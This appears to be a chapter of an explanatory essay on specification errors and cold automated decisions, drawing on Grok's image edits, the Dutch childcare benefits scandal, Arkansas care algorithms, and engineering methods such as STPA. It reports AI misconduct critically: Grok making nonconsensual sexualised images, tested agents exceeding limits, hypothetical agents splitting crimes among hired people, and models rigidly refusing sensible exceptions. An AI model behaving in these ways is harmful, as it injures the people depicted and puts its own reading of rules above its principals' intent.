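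*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who stops his Toyota ahead of a Waymo, places orange traffic cones around it and throws eggs. The cones trap the car because it treats them as marking a closed area. Cones are supposed to mean that someone with authority has closed the road, but the software cannot tell who put them there. A human driver could get out and move them.

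Waymo says a man in Denver has trapped and egged its cars at least 30 times, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). At least one car had a passenger. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that the passenger said he was more shocked than scared. Cleaning has cost the company about $2,000. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because the eggs had not damaged the cars, but that reason does not address passengers who cannot leave. The prosecutors are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop the man.

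### Grok and the permissive rule

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, a social network that the company also owned. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same conversation, often where the woman and her acquaintances would see them. The users only had to ask, without deceiving the system or waiting for a particular situation.

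The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. It did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the sexualised images depicted real people who had not consented.

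xAI publishes some of Grok's standing instructions. Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that they told the model to "assume good intent" and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. They also stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage. The same instructions prohibited any help with child sexual abuse material, so xAI had not meant to permit everything that Grok produced. The published text does not show how far these particular sentences contributed, because an image generator usually has filters of its own.

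Assuming good intent is a sensible default for many questions. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, and refusing to answer would leave them less safe. But the decision to edit a stranger's photograph should depend on whether the person pictured has agreed, not on the user's intent, and Grok received no information about consent. A rule that permits the edit unless there is evidence of bad intent will permit it nearly every time. This is a specification error, and better recognition of bad intent would not fully correct it, because a user who means no harm may still lack consent.

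X restricted image generation on its network to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often stating that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. Telling Grok that the person had not consented did not reliably stop it. The rates do not measure ordinary use, because the reporters wrote their requests to test the new limits.

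Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission on 26 January. Ofcom and the Commission both set out to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before anyone misused Grok. Musk had put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

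### Who the law treats as the offender

Musk is right about the users. A person who deliberately plants an instruction, traps a passenger or requests a forged intimate image is still responsible when a machine carries out the act. Since February 2026, British law has made it an offence to create or request such an image of an adult without their consent. It is harder to decide whether anyone else is also guilty, and who is guilty when no human intended the crime.

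The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). The first treats the machine as an innocent agent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal, and the person behind it as the perpetrator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the principle with an old English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, intending to kill her. She did not know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

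This model, in which a guilty person uses the agent as a tool, suits prompt injection well because whoever plants the instruction wants the result. It does not help when the person who instructed the agent wanted something lawful. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme.

Under Hallevy's second model, a programmer or user can be liable for a crime that nobody intended if it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did and they should have foreseen it. Critics object that the model can be too broad, because almost any harm seems foreseeable after it has happened. It can also be too narrow, because many offences require intention or knowledge, not just carelessness.

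Krook considers a case where a user tells an agent to commit one crime and it commits another. He suggests that the user's liability for the second crime depends on whether they foresaw it as possible. He relies on *Chan Wing-Siu*, a 1984 decision, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and held that foresight is only evidence of intention. English courts would therefore convict fewer of these users than Krook's account implies.

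Bo examines the programmer's responsibility more closely, for driverless cars and autonomous weapons. On causation, she notes that a death may not have occurred without a programmer's work, but the same is true of many other people's work, and years may separate the programming from the crash. She proposes that a programmer can be responsible for a risk if he could understand and foresee it and if preventing it was part of his job. He can therefore be responsible for a badly designed algorithm, but generally not for mislabelled training data, because other people usually supply the labels. His responsibility for an outsider's attack depends on whether he could have foreseen it and should have guarded against it.

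On this view, programmers' responsibility grows with their knowledge of how systems fail. Bo assumes that they do not yet know enough about learned systems to owe a duty of care over every failure. That assumption is already hard to defend for prompt injection. A developer who has read the published success rates of these attacks cannot plausibly say that he did not foresee one, although he might reasonably say that no complete defence existed.

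Bo's test is weak because it relies on the programmer's "functions", and a company decides how to divide its work. She places the design of the interface between car and driver outside those functions, for instance. If one team designs the braking, another designs the warnings and a manager decides how the two fit together, a fatal combination may fall outside everyone's functions. Only the operator was convicted in Uber's case, and a test based on individual functions might not have changed that. Bo acknowledges that the number of people involved makes it hard to single anyone out, and she leaves liability for assisting someone else's crime to a separate analysis.

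In Hallevy's third model, the machine itself is guilty. He argues that a program can meet the mental requirement for a crime if it takes in facts, analyses them and acts towards an aim, and he suggests punishments such as deletion or a period out of service. The idea has some appeal in cases like that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot encouraged him when he said he planned to kill the Queen. Krook, who describes the trial, thinks a human who had written the same words would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

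But punishment is supposed to deter people or express blame that the offender can understand, and deleting one copy of a program doesn't obviously do either. Krook rejects direct liability as impractical and points out that the law currently treats AI as property, without a mind that could be guilty. Companies might also shift the blame onto their software. Hallevy replies that the machine's liability would add to that of the people involved, not replace it.

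Krook adds that an AI agent could carry out a crime through people it hires. An agent with a payment card can post jobs on freelance platforms, and a website called RentAHuman exists for agents to hire people. The agent could divide the crime into legal errands, such as renting a storage room or collecting a parcel, and give each to a different person. None of them would know enough to be guilty. Krook argues that if the user had not intended a crime either, there would be a victim but no offender. He calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

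Krook's scenarios are imagined, and the jobs he found on RentAHuman were harmless, such as bringing a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. His argument for a liability gap also depends partly on the assumption that neither the user nor the developer could foresee what the agent would do. But a user who gives an agent money and broad instructions after reading reports of agents exceeding their instructions may well be reckless, and Krook accepts recklessness as one basis for liability.

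He would go further and impose strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, on users and hired helpers for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability would give users a reason to supervise their agents, but it is much harder to justify for the helpers. A courier who collects a sealed parcel for an unknown client cannot see the rest of the plan, and the doctrine of the innocent agent developed to protect people in his position.

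## Why automated decisions can be cold

A decision can ruin a family even when everyone involved follows the rules and nobody intends harm. A decision is cold when it follows a rule and ignores hardship. Cold decisions do lasting harm mainly when the rule allows no exceptions, the person affected has to prove the decision wrong, and the agency collects the money before hearing their case. Automation can repeat such a decision thousands of times and give officials a result they are inclined to trust. All of this happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although people made many of the decisions.

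### Full repayment for small faults

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. The benefits office of the Tax and Customs Administration pays the allowance in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes how the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance when it found a fault in a parent's file, such as a missing signature or a personal contribution that the parent had not fully paid. The office did this even though parents had already spent the money on childcare.

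The state reimbursed up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €15,000 a year, and each leaves €300 of its own contribution unpaid.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the year | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Family's own contribution | €600 | €10,000 |
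| Repayment if the allowance covers only costs actually paid | €288 | €100 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €14,400 | €5,000 |

"All or nothing" multiplies both debts by 50, and the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same fault.

The law did not require this. In 2009 the benefits office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had paid no contribution. He thought that reading of the law was "arguable", but advised that the office could set a lower allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits. The office chose zero, and later applied the same rule to administrative errors. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, allowed this until October 2019. By then officials believed that only a new law could change the rule.

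A hardship clause would have let the office depart from the rule in extreme cases. The Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused, in effect because an office with so many payments to make "should operate like a machine". Leaving out the clause was therefore deliberate, but the "all or nothing" rule itself was probably a specification error, since the inquiry found no sign that legislators had actively wanted it.

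### Proof and enforcement

Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the allowance, and according to Amnesty International, officials often would not tell them which document was missing. Even an honest, organised parent may fail to produce every document. Suppose she needs 20 documents from several years ago and has a 97 per cent chance of finding each one. Her chance of finding all of them is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, so under an "all or nothing" rule, 46 per cent of such parents would lose the whole allowance. If the office named the missing documents and half of them then turned up, the figure would fall to 26 per cent. The benefits office was legally required to give parents a second chance to send documents, but it did not do so in every case until 2020.

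The Dutch benefits office often took enforcement action before investigating. When it suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, it could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it. Senior officials internally described the dilemma as 80 per cent of the parents being in the wrong and 20 per cent not, but the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry found no figures to support this ratio. In CAF 11, the case that first drew wide attention, the office pursued several hundred families even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Parents could object, but the office handled objections slowly and did not review them independently of the official who had made the first decision.

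The office also had a financial reason to be strict. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on the condition that it recouped this sum every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. The amount of money recovered is a poor measure of how much fraud was prevented, because €14,400 counts the same whether it comes from a swindler or a mother who missed a payment.

Officials could make a debt much harder to repay by attributing it to malice or gross negligence. A parent without this label could ask for a personal plan and pay what she could afford for two years. The office could then take the rest only from her benefits and tax rebates, for another three years. A parent with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €600 a month on a debt of €14,400. If she fell behind, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and she might not get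 debt counselling. A common reason for the label was late reporting that childcare had ended.

Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later check of a random sample found it unjustified in 94 per cent of cases, because there was no clear evidence, or officials had not properly recorded their reason or told the parent what it was. Some of these parents may still have been at fault. Amnesty International says officials applied the label by default to parents classed as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. The parliamentary inquiry found only a 2016 memo proposing such a default, and could not establish what became of it.

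### What the risk model added

In 2013 the office began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand but could not see why they had scored highly. According to Amnesty International, a parent's payments stopped as soon as the model selected her.

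The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks, as reported in NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch* (2022).

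The model influenced who was checked, and the repayment rule determined how much they owed if the check found a fault. Suppose that half of all checks find a €300 shortfall like the one in the table, and that the model doubles a low-income family's chance of a check from 5 to 10 per cent. The family's expected repayment then rises from €360 to €720 under "all or nothing", but only from €7.20 to €14.40 under the proportionate rule. Taking nationality out of the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but repayments of tens of thousands of euros would still have depended on a signature. A proportionate rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin but left the discrimination in place.

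The strict reading was also four years older than the model, and many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare organisation they used, not because of a score. Blaming the affair on an algorithm alone is therefore misleading. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important aspect of the affair. The 2020 inquiry treated nationality in risk profiles as outside its remit, so either report alone gives a partial picture.

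### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. By February 2026 all the recognised victims had received a full assessment, which brings each of them at least €30,000, according to the Dutch government's online statement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The average is over €40,000. About 7,400 parents had objected to their assessments.

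Parents who lost more than this, such as a home or a job, can claim additional damages. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that by March around 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received compensation. On 3 June the Council of State found that decisions on parents' actual losses had become completely stuck, and that fining the benefits office for delay no longer helped. A district court declined to follow this ruling, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*. The court still orders the office to pay €50 for each day of delay, up to €15,000, because parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment.

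The cabinet wants everyone entitled to additional damages to have an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most of these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some families will therefore have waited more than a decade for the state to undo a decision it enforced immediately.

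### Hours of care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, elderly and disabled people lost help with dressing and bathing because the state changed how it calculated their needs. Unlike the Dutch office, the state alleged no fault. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to set each person's hours of home care. In January 2016 the state began to set them with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. An assessor asks the person a long list of questions, and software uses the answers to place her in a group with a fixed number of hours. One changed answer can move her into a group with far fewer hours.

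*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), by Colin Lecher for The Verge, describes how an algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The assessor could not explain the result or change it.

Lecher also reports two coding errors that emerged during litigation. The software company had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes-related problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours. In another case, an assessor truthfully recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. The question did not allow for a missing foot, so no programmer could have found the mistake in the code.

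The people affected won in court mostly on procedure. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change, according to *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), a statement by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers brought the case. Seven recipients sued in a state court the following January. They said the new method had cut hours by an average of 43 per cent, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

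In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule for it. A week later he ordered officials to explain why he should not hold them in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018). He then found them in contempt because they had adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court* reports that the Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule complied with his order. None of these rulings stopped a state from setting hours of care by formula, as long as it announced the formula correctly.

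Three disabled residents later sued over cuts in the same programme, and in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle the case, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

### Equity, and where discretion goes

Aristotle described the underlying problem in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers therefore provide for the usual case, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes this to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. He calls the correction equity, in which the judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent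 to fit the shape of the stone.

In the notation of the first section, the law prescribes *D*(*x*), and the judge substitutes *I*(*x*) where the two differ. To do this, somebody has to know the facts, *x*, and have the authority to depart from *D*. The Arkansas assessor sat in Tammy Dobbs's home and could see what Dobbs needed, but had no such authority. The Dutch officials often had neither the facts nor the authority.

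Equity in this sense corrects only results that the lawmaker did not foresee or intend. It would not have helped Mrs Hale in the version of the pension story where the legislature meant to take back the money she had spent on her husband's funeral. When a rule is harsh on purpose, people can get relief only if the legislature has included a hardship clause that permits exceptions.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis describe how computers changed the authority of officials. In older agencies, officials met applicants and used their own judgement. Later, they followed on-screen instructions about what to ask and often what to decide. In "system-level" agencies, such as those handling Dutch student grants and traffic fines, software processes routine cases from start to finish, and staff mainly build the system and deal with complaints.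 They argue that discretion then passes to the people who turn the law into software.

The system's designers decide, for instance, whether a contribution that a parent has partly paid counts as paid. Their choice affects every family in the country, whereas a harsh caseworker affects only her own clients. They also make it before a family applies, so the family cannot plead with them.

The Dutch scandal fits this account only in part. The system left little room for leniency, but officials had a great deal of discretion over whom to accuse of malice or gross negligence, and in many cases no second person reviewed their decision. More discretion of that kind would hardly have helped the parents.

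### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules have advantages. People in the same position get the same result, and they can work it out beforehand. When officials have discretion, one who can waive a widow's debt can also use that power to favor a relative. An applicant who writes persuasive letters may also do better than one who struggles with the language, even if the second needs help more.

Medicaid pays for the Arkansas programme. When Judge Griffen barred the algorithm, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state that it could not go back to nurses' discretion, because the agency would not approve a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The agency had reason to worry that two equally disabled people might get different amounts of care because they had different nurses.

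Judges with discretion can decide similar cases very differently. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions by judges in the same American courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. For many of those applicants, a mediocre formula might have been fairer than a decision that depended on which judge they were assigned.

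But consistency is only as good as the rule being applied. The Dutch office treated like cases alike when it reclaimed a full year's allowance from every parent with a missing signature. The Arkansas software applied the same faulty code to everyone with cerebral palsy. A formula can also treat different cases alike, because it compares people only on the facts it records.

### Exceptions with reasons

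Defenders of discretion can reply that officials can grant exceptions openly and without favouritism. The law can state the grounds for an exception, and the official can give written reasons for a second official to check. The agency can then publish the decision without the person's name. If it has excused one parent for a missing signature, the next parent can cite that decision, and anyone can check whether officials' relatives are excused unusually often. When an exception keeps recurring, the agency has learned that its rule is wrong and can change it.

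This addresses the worry about favouritism fairly well, but it does less for people who never ask. An agency can partly solve that by automatically sending some cases to an official, such as those where a repayment exceeds a month's income.

Handling exceptions need not take much work if they are rare. Suppose 500,000 families receive a benefit, 1 per cent of them ask for an exception each year, and each request takes three hours. That is 15,000 hours of work a year, or about nine full-time staff. The Dutch cabinet's fear that exceptions would overload the system looks exaggerated at this workload.

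Standard compensation is much more realistic when a rule has gone wrong for tens of thousands of people, as the compensation scheme shows. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to calculate their actual losses individually, which would have taken 15 years at its current pace. The government has asked them to choose between two faster routes that offer standard amounts. The state harmed parents by ignoring their circumstances, but it now needs fixed sums to pay them within a reasonable time. Amnesty International fairly criticised the original flat payment for taking no account of individual cases. But individual assessment can mean waiting until one's children have grown up, and Rijksoverheid warns that a precise calculation may also produce a smaller sum.

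Parents can take one of two faster routes. They can fill in an online form, which can produce an offer in about a month, or tell their story to the foundation, which takes three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010. They may distrust a form run by the finance ministry, or want a person to hear them after years of letters that explained nothing.

Exceptions therefore work best alongside a rule that is right for most people. A change to the rule helped future Dutch parents most. Since 25 December 2019, the office has set the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent has paid.

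### Whether human reviewers help

Governments often try to prevent cold decisions by requiring a person to review what the software recommends. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm's advice is wrong. The requirement also makes a flawed system look safe and gives the agency a reviewer to blame when it fails. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then examine the agency's plan and reject it.

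*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether radiologists defer to AI. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
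| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could all at least see the scan, while the Dutch officials who checked applications could not see why the model had selected each one.

However, people do not necessarily trust computers more than other advisers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about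 the ethnic group of the person it concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare scandal had recently made them alert to it.

If people defer to advice whatever its source, reviewers would be no more critical of an expert's memo than of the software. They need evidence to check the advice against, such as the image that safety staff in Baltimore looked at before cancelling the false gun alert. They also need enough time and the power to overrule the result. If they have to explain their decisions when they disagree with the computer, they should also have to when they agree.

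### Whether language models can make exceptions

A language model can read a letter about a funeral or an amputated foot, which older software could not, and could in principle notice hardship in millions of files. But early evidence suggests that a model that can read the letter won't necessarily make an exception. Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave models small tasks with a rule that made little sense in the circumstances. One task was to buy flour for no more than $10 when the shop charged $10.01. Most people would pay the extra cent, but the models tended to keep to the limit.

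Telling the models to apply an ethical framework did not make them more flexible, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Further training on human decisions worked much better, especially when the examples included people's explanations. The improvement also carried over to new kinds of situations. These results give some support for recording the reasons for exceptions, not just whether each one was approved or refused.

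Companies have since replaced the models in that study, and the stakes were a cent's worth of flour, far less than a family's home. Several newer agents that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute tested showed the opposite fault, exceeding limits that nobody had meant to waive. A model that readily makes exceptions would also attract people who invent hardships, and they could send the same successful letter a thousand times.

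An agency could limit both risks by letting a model grant exceptions of up to a few hundred euros on its own, but requiring it to pass every refusal and every large request to an official. If the model wrongly excused a parent's €288, the state would lose only that amount, but a wrongful refusal could start the process that ends with the sale of her home.

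## Finding errors before they cause harm

Capping the amount that a model may grant on its own limits the damage from a wrong decision but doesn't make one less likely. Designers can reduce wrong decisions earlier, when they write the specification, choose the objective and decide which inputs to accept. A system that can hurt people needs several precautions because each one misses some kinds of error.

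### Deriving unsafe actions before writing the rules

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous behaviour while a system is still being designed. Older methods mostly identify parts that might fail, but accidents also happen when every part works as required, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in *STPA Handbook*. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Travelling on a ferry triggered the device, so the cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

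Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. They then work out when each command would be unsafe, and finally how each unsafe command could come about.

The pension agency from the first section might start with three hazards:

- H1: a living pensioner receives no money on the day it is due.
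- H2: the agency pays a pensioner who has died.
- H3: the agency reclaims money that a survivor has already spent.

Its program has one relevant command, to withhold payment. According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in only four ways.

| The command is unsafe because the program | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Does not give it | The program does not withhold payment after a pensioner has died | H2 |
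| Gives it | The program withholds payment while the pensioner is alive | H1 |
| Gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program starts to withhold payment two months after a death | H2, H3 |
| Ends it too soon or continues it too long | The program still withholds payment after the register office has corrected a false entry | H1 |

Each row describes the real situation, not what the program has on record. For example, a row would say "while the pensioner is alive" rather than "when the program wrongly lists her as dead", because the second wording would assume one cause and could hide others.

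The agency then turns each row into a requirement. The last row would become a requirement that the program resume payment, with arrears, within a day of a correction. Mrs Hale's pension stayed closed because the program had no such rule. Working through the table makes an official consider how payments restart, which she has little reason to do when writing rules for stopping them.

The analysts would consider a clerk's mistake, a program that doesn't compare pension numbers, and a nephew's forged entry as possible causes for the second row. They can also use the diagram to find another problem. Mrs Hale's telephone call is feedback, but if the person who answers can only take a message, nobody who hears from her can restart her pension.

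Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison their own method, STPA, found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports on 21 students in Stuttgart who were trained to use STPA and two older techniques, one that works backwards from an accident and one that works forwards from the failure of each part. STPA was the most effective at identifying safety requirements, which supports the claim about thoroughness, but it also took the most time, which counts against the claim about cost. The experiment did not measure whether the extra requirements prevent accidents.

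The work also needs experts, and engineers mainly do it where lives are at stake, as in aviation, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). A benefit office may never consider it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which uses the wrongful denial of welfare benefits as its running example, describes a compromise in which outside participants mapped only the system of controls and the researchers used those maps in a full analysis.

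Leveson and Thomas call their four categories provably complete, but there is no proof that the list of hazards is complete. If the agency's analysts had left out H3, the table would contain nothing about widowers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI partly by adding social harms to the losses analysts consider. The method can therefore catch a cold rule if somebody counts hardship as a loss. By design, STPA also leaves out how likely each unsafe action is, so an agency with a hundred rows needs another way to decide which to fix first.

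### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262, an older standard for carmakers, covers malfunctions such as a broken circuit or a software fault. It does not cover a car that is dangerous even when everything works, like the Uber car that delayed braking as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers this kind of danger. It addresses insufficient specifications, which correspond closely to specification errors, and insufficient performance, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian in heavy rain.

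The SOTIF standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains. Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. If they know of one, they can change the system or restrict its use, for instance by keeping the car off the road in fog. They cannot do this for unknown scenarios, so they have to set a limit for the remaining risk and show that the car stays below it. After release, they monitor the cars to check whether their estimate of that risk was right, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

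Uber knew that pedestrians might cross in the middle of the block, and its training course warned operators about it. Waymo probably didn't know that its two rules about buses conflicted until its cars began to pass the buses. The standard would have helped more directly with the pedestrian crossing than with the conflicting rules.

ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse and the work of remote assistants, so it covers the wrong answer that a remote assistant in Michigan gave about a school bus. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so trapping robotaxis with traffic cones may fall outside both this standard and the one for malfunctions. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists a revision as a working draft under study since July 2026. The standard records what experts agree developers should do, which is weaker evidence than a comparison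 of crash rates with and without the standard.

### What a proof can show

Testers can try only some of a program's possible inputs. In formal verification, engineers write the specification in mathematical language and prove that the program follows it for every input the specification allows. In the notation of the first section, they prove that *R*(*x′*) = *D*(*x′*) for every allowed *x′*. Formal verification could have caught the error in the Arkansas code that miscalculated care for people with cerebral palsy, if someone had first written down exactly how the formula should calculate their care.

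The proof does not show that the specification matches what people wanted (*D*(*x*) = *I*(*x*)). Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software's requirements. The software probably registered such a signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers could have proved that the software met its requirements, and the lander would still have crashed.

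Engineers cannot prove mathematically that a specification matches what people want, because the proof would need a precise statement of what people want. That statement would be another specification, which might also be wrong.

Writing rules precisely can expose what they leave out. Ladkin (2010), in *Securing the Interface*, proposes that every situation a system can reach should have an explicit procedure for everyone involved. He describes how Bernd Sieker translated the German rules for dispatching trains on lines without signals into a series of formal models. In several of them, the rules gave no explicit procedure for leaving some intermediate states. Sieker filled these gaps with interpretation and common sense.

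The same check works for the pension program. A file can be open or closed, and the register can contain a death entry or not, which makes four combinations. The original rules cover an open file with an entry (stop), an open file without one (pay) and a closed file with one (do not pay). They omit the fourth, a closed file without an entry, which is Mrs Hale's position after the correction. A computer could find this gap without any knowledge of pensions. But it would not flag a rule that reclaims a widow's funeral money, because that rule covers its case completely.

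Formal verification is also hard to apply to learned models. No formula defines what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers cannot prove that a camera system recognises every pedestrian.

### Stress-testing a language model's rules

Developers write specifications for language models in ordinary language, and the rules can contradict each other without anyone noticing. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions and gaps in these specifications by looking for questions on which models disagree.

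Researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests where no answer could fully serve both values, along with variants in which the user leaned towards one of them. This produced over 410,000 requests. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

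Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. They set the disagreement threshold at 1.5, the standard deviation when half of the models score 5 and the other half score 2. Of 300,000 sufficiently different requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

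The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three judge models from different companies.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers passed | Judges flagged all five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

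If five models answer differently and every answer seems to break a rule, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such a conflict between the instruction to assume good intentions and the safety rules. When a risky request could come from a genuine researcher, answering breaks one rule and refusing breaks the other. They also found gaps in the rules. All five models rightly refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and nothing in the Model Spec favored those answers.

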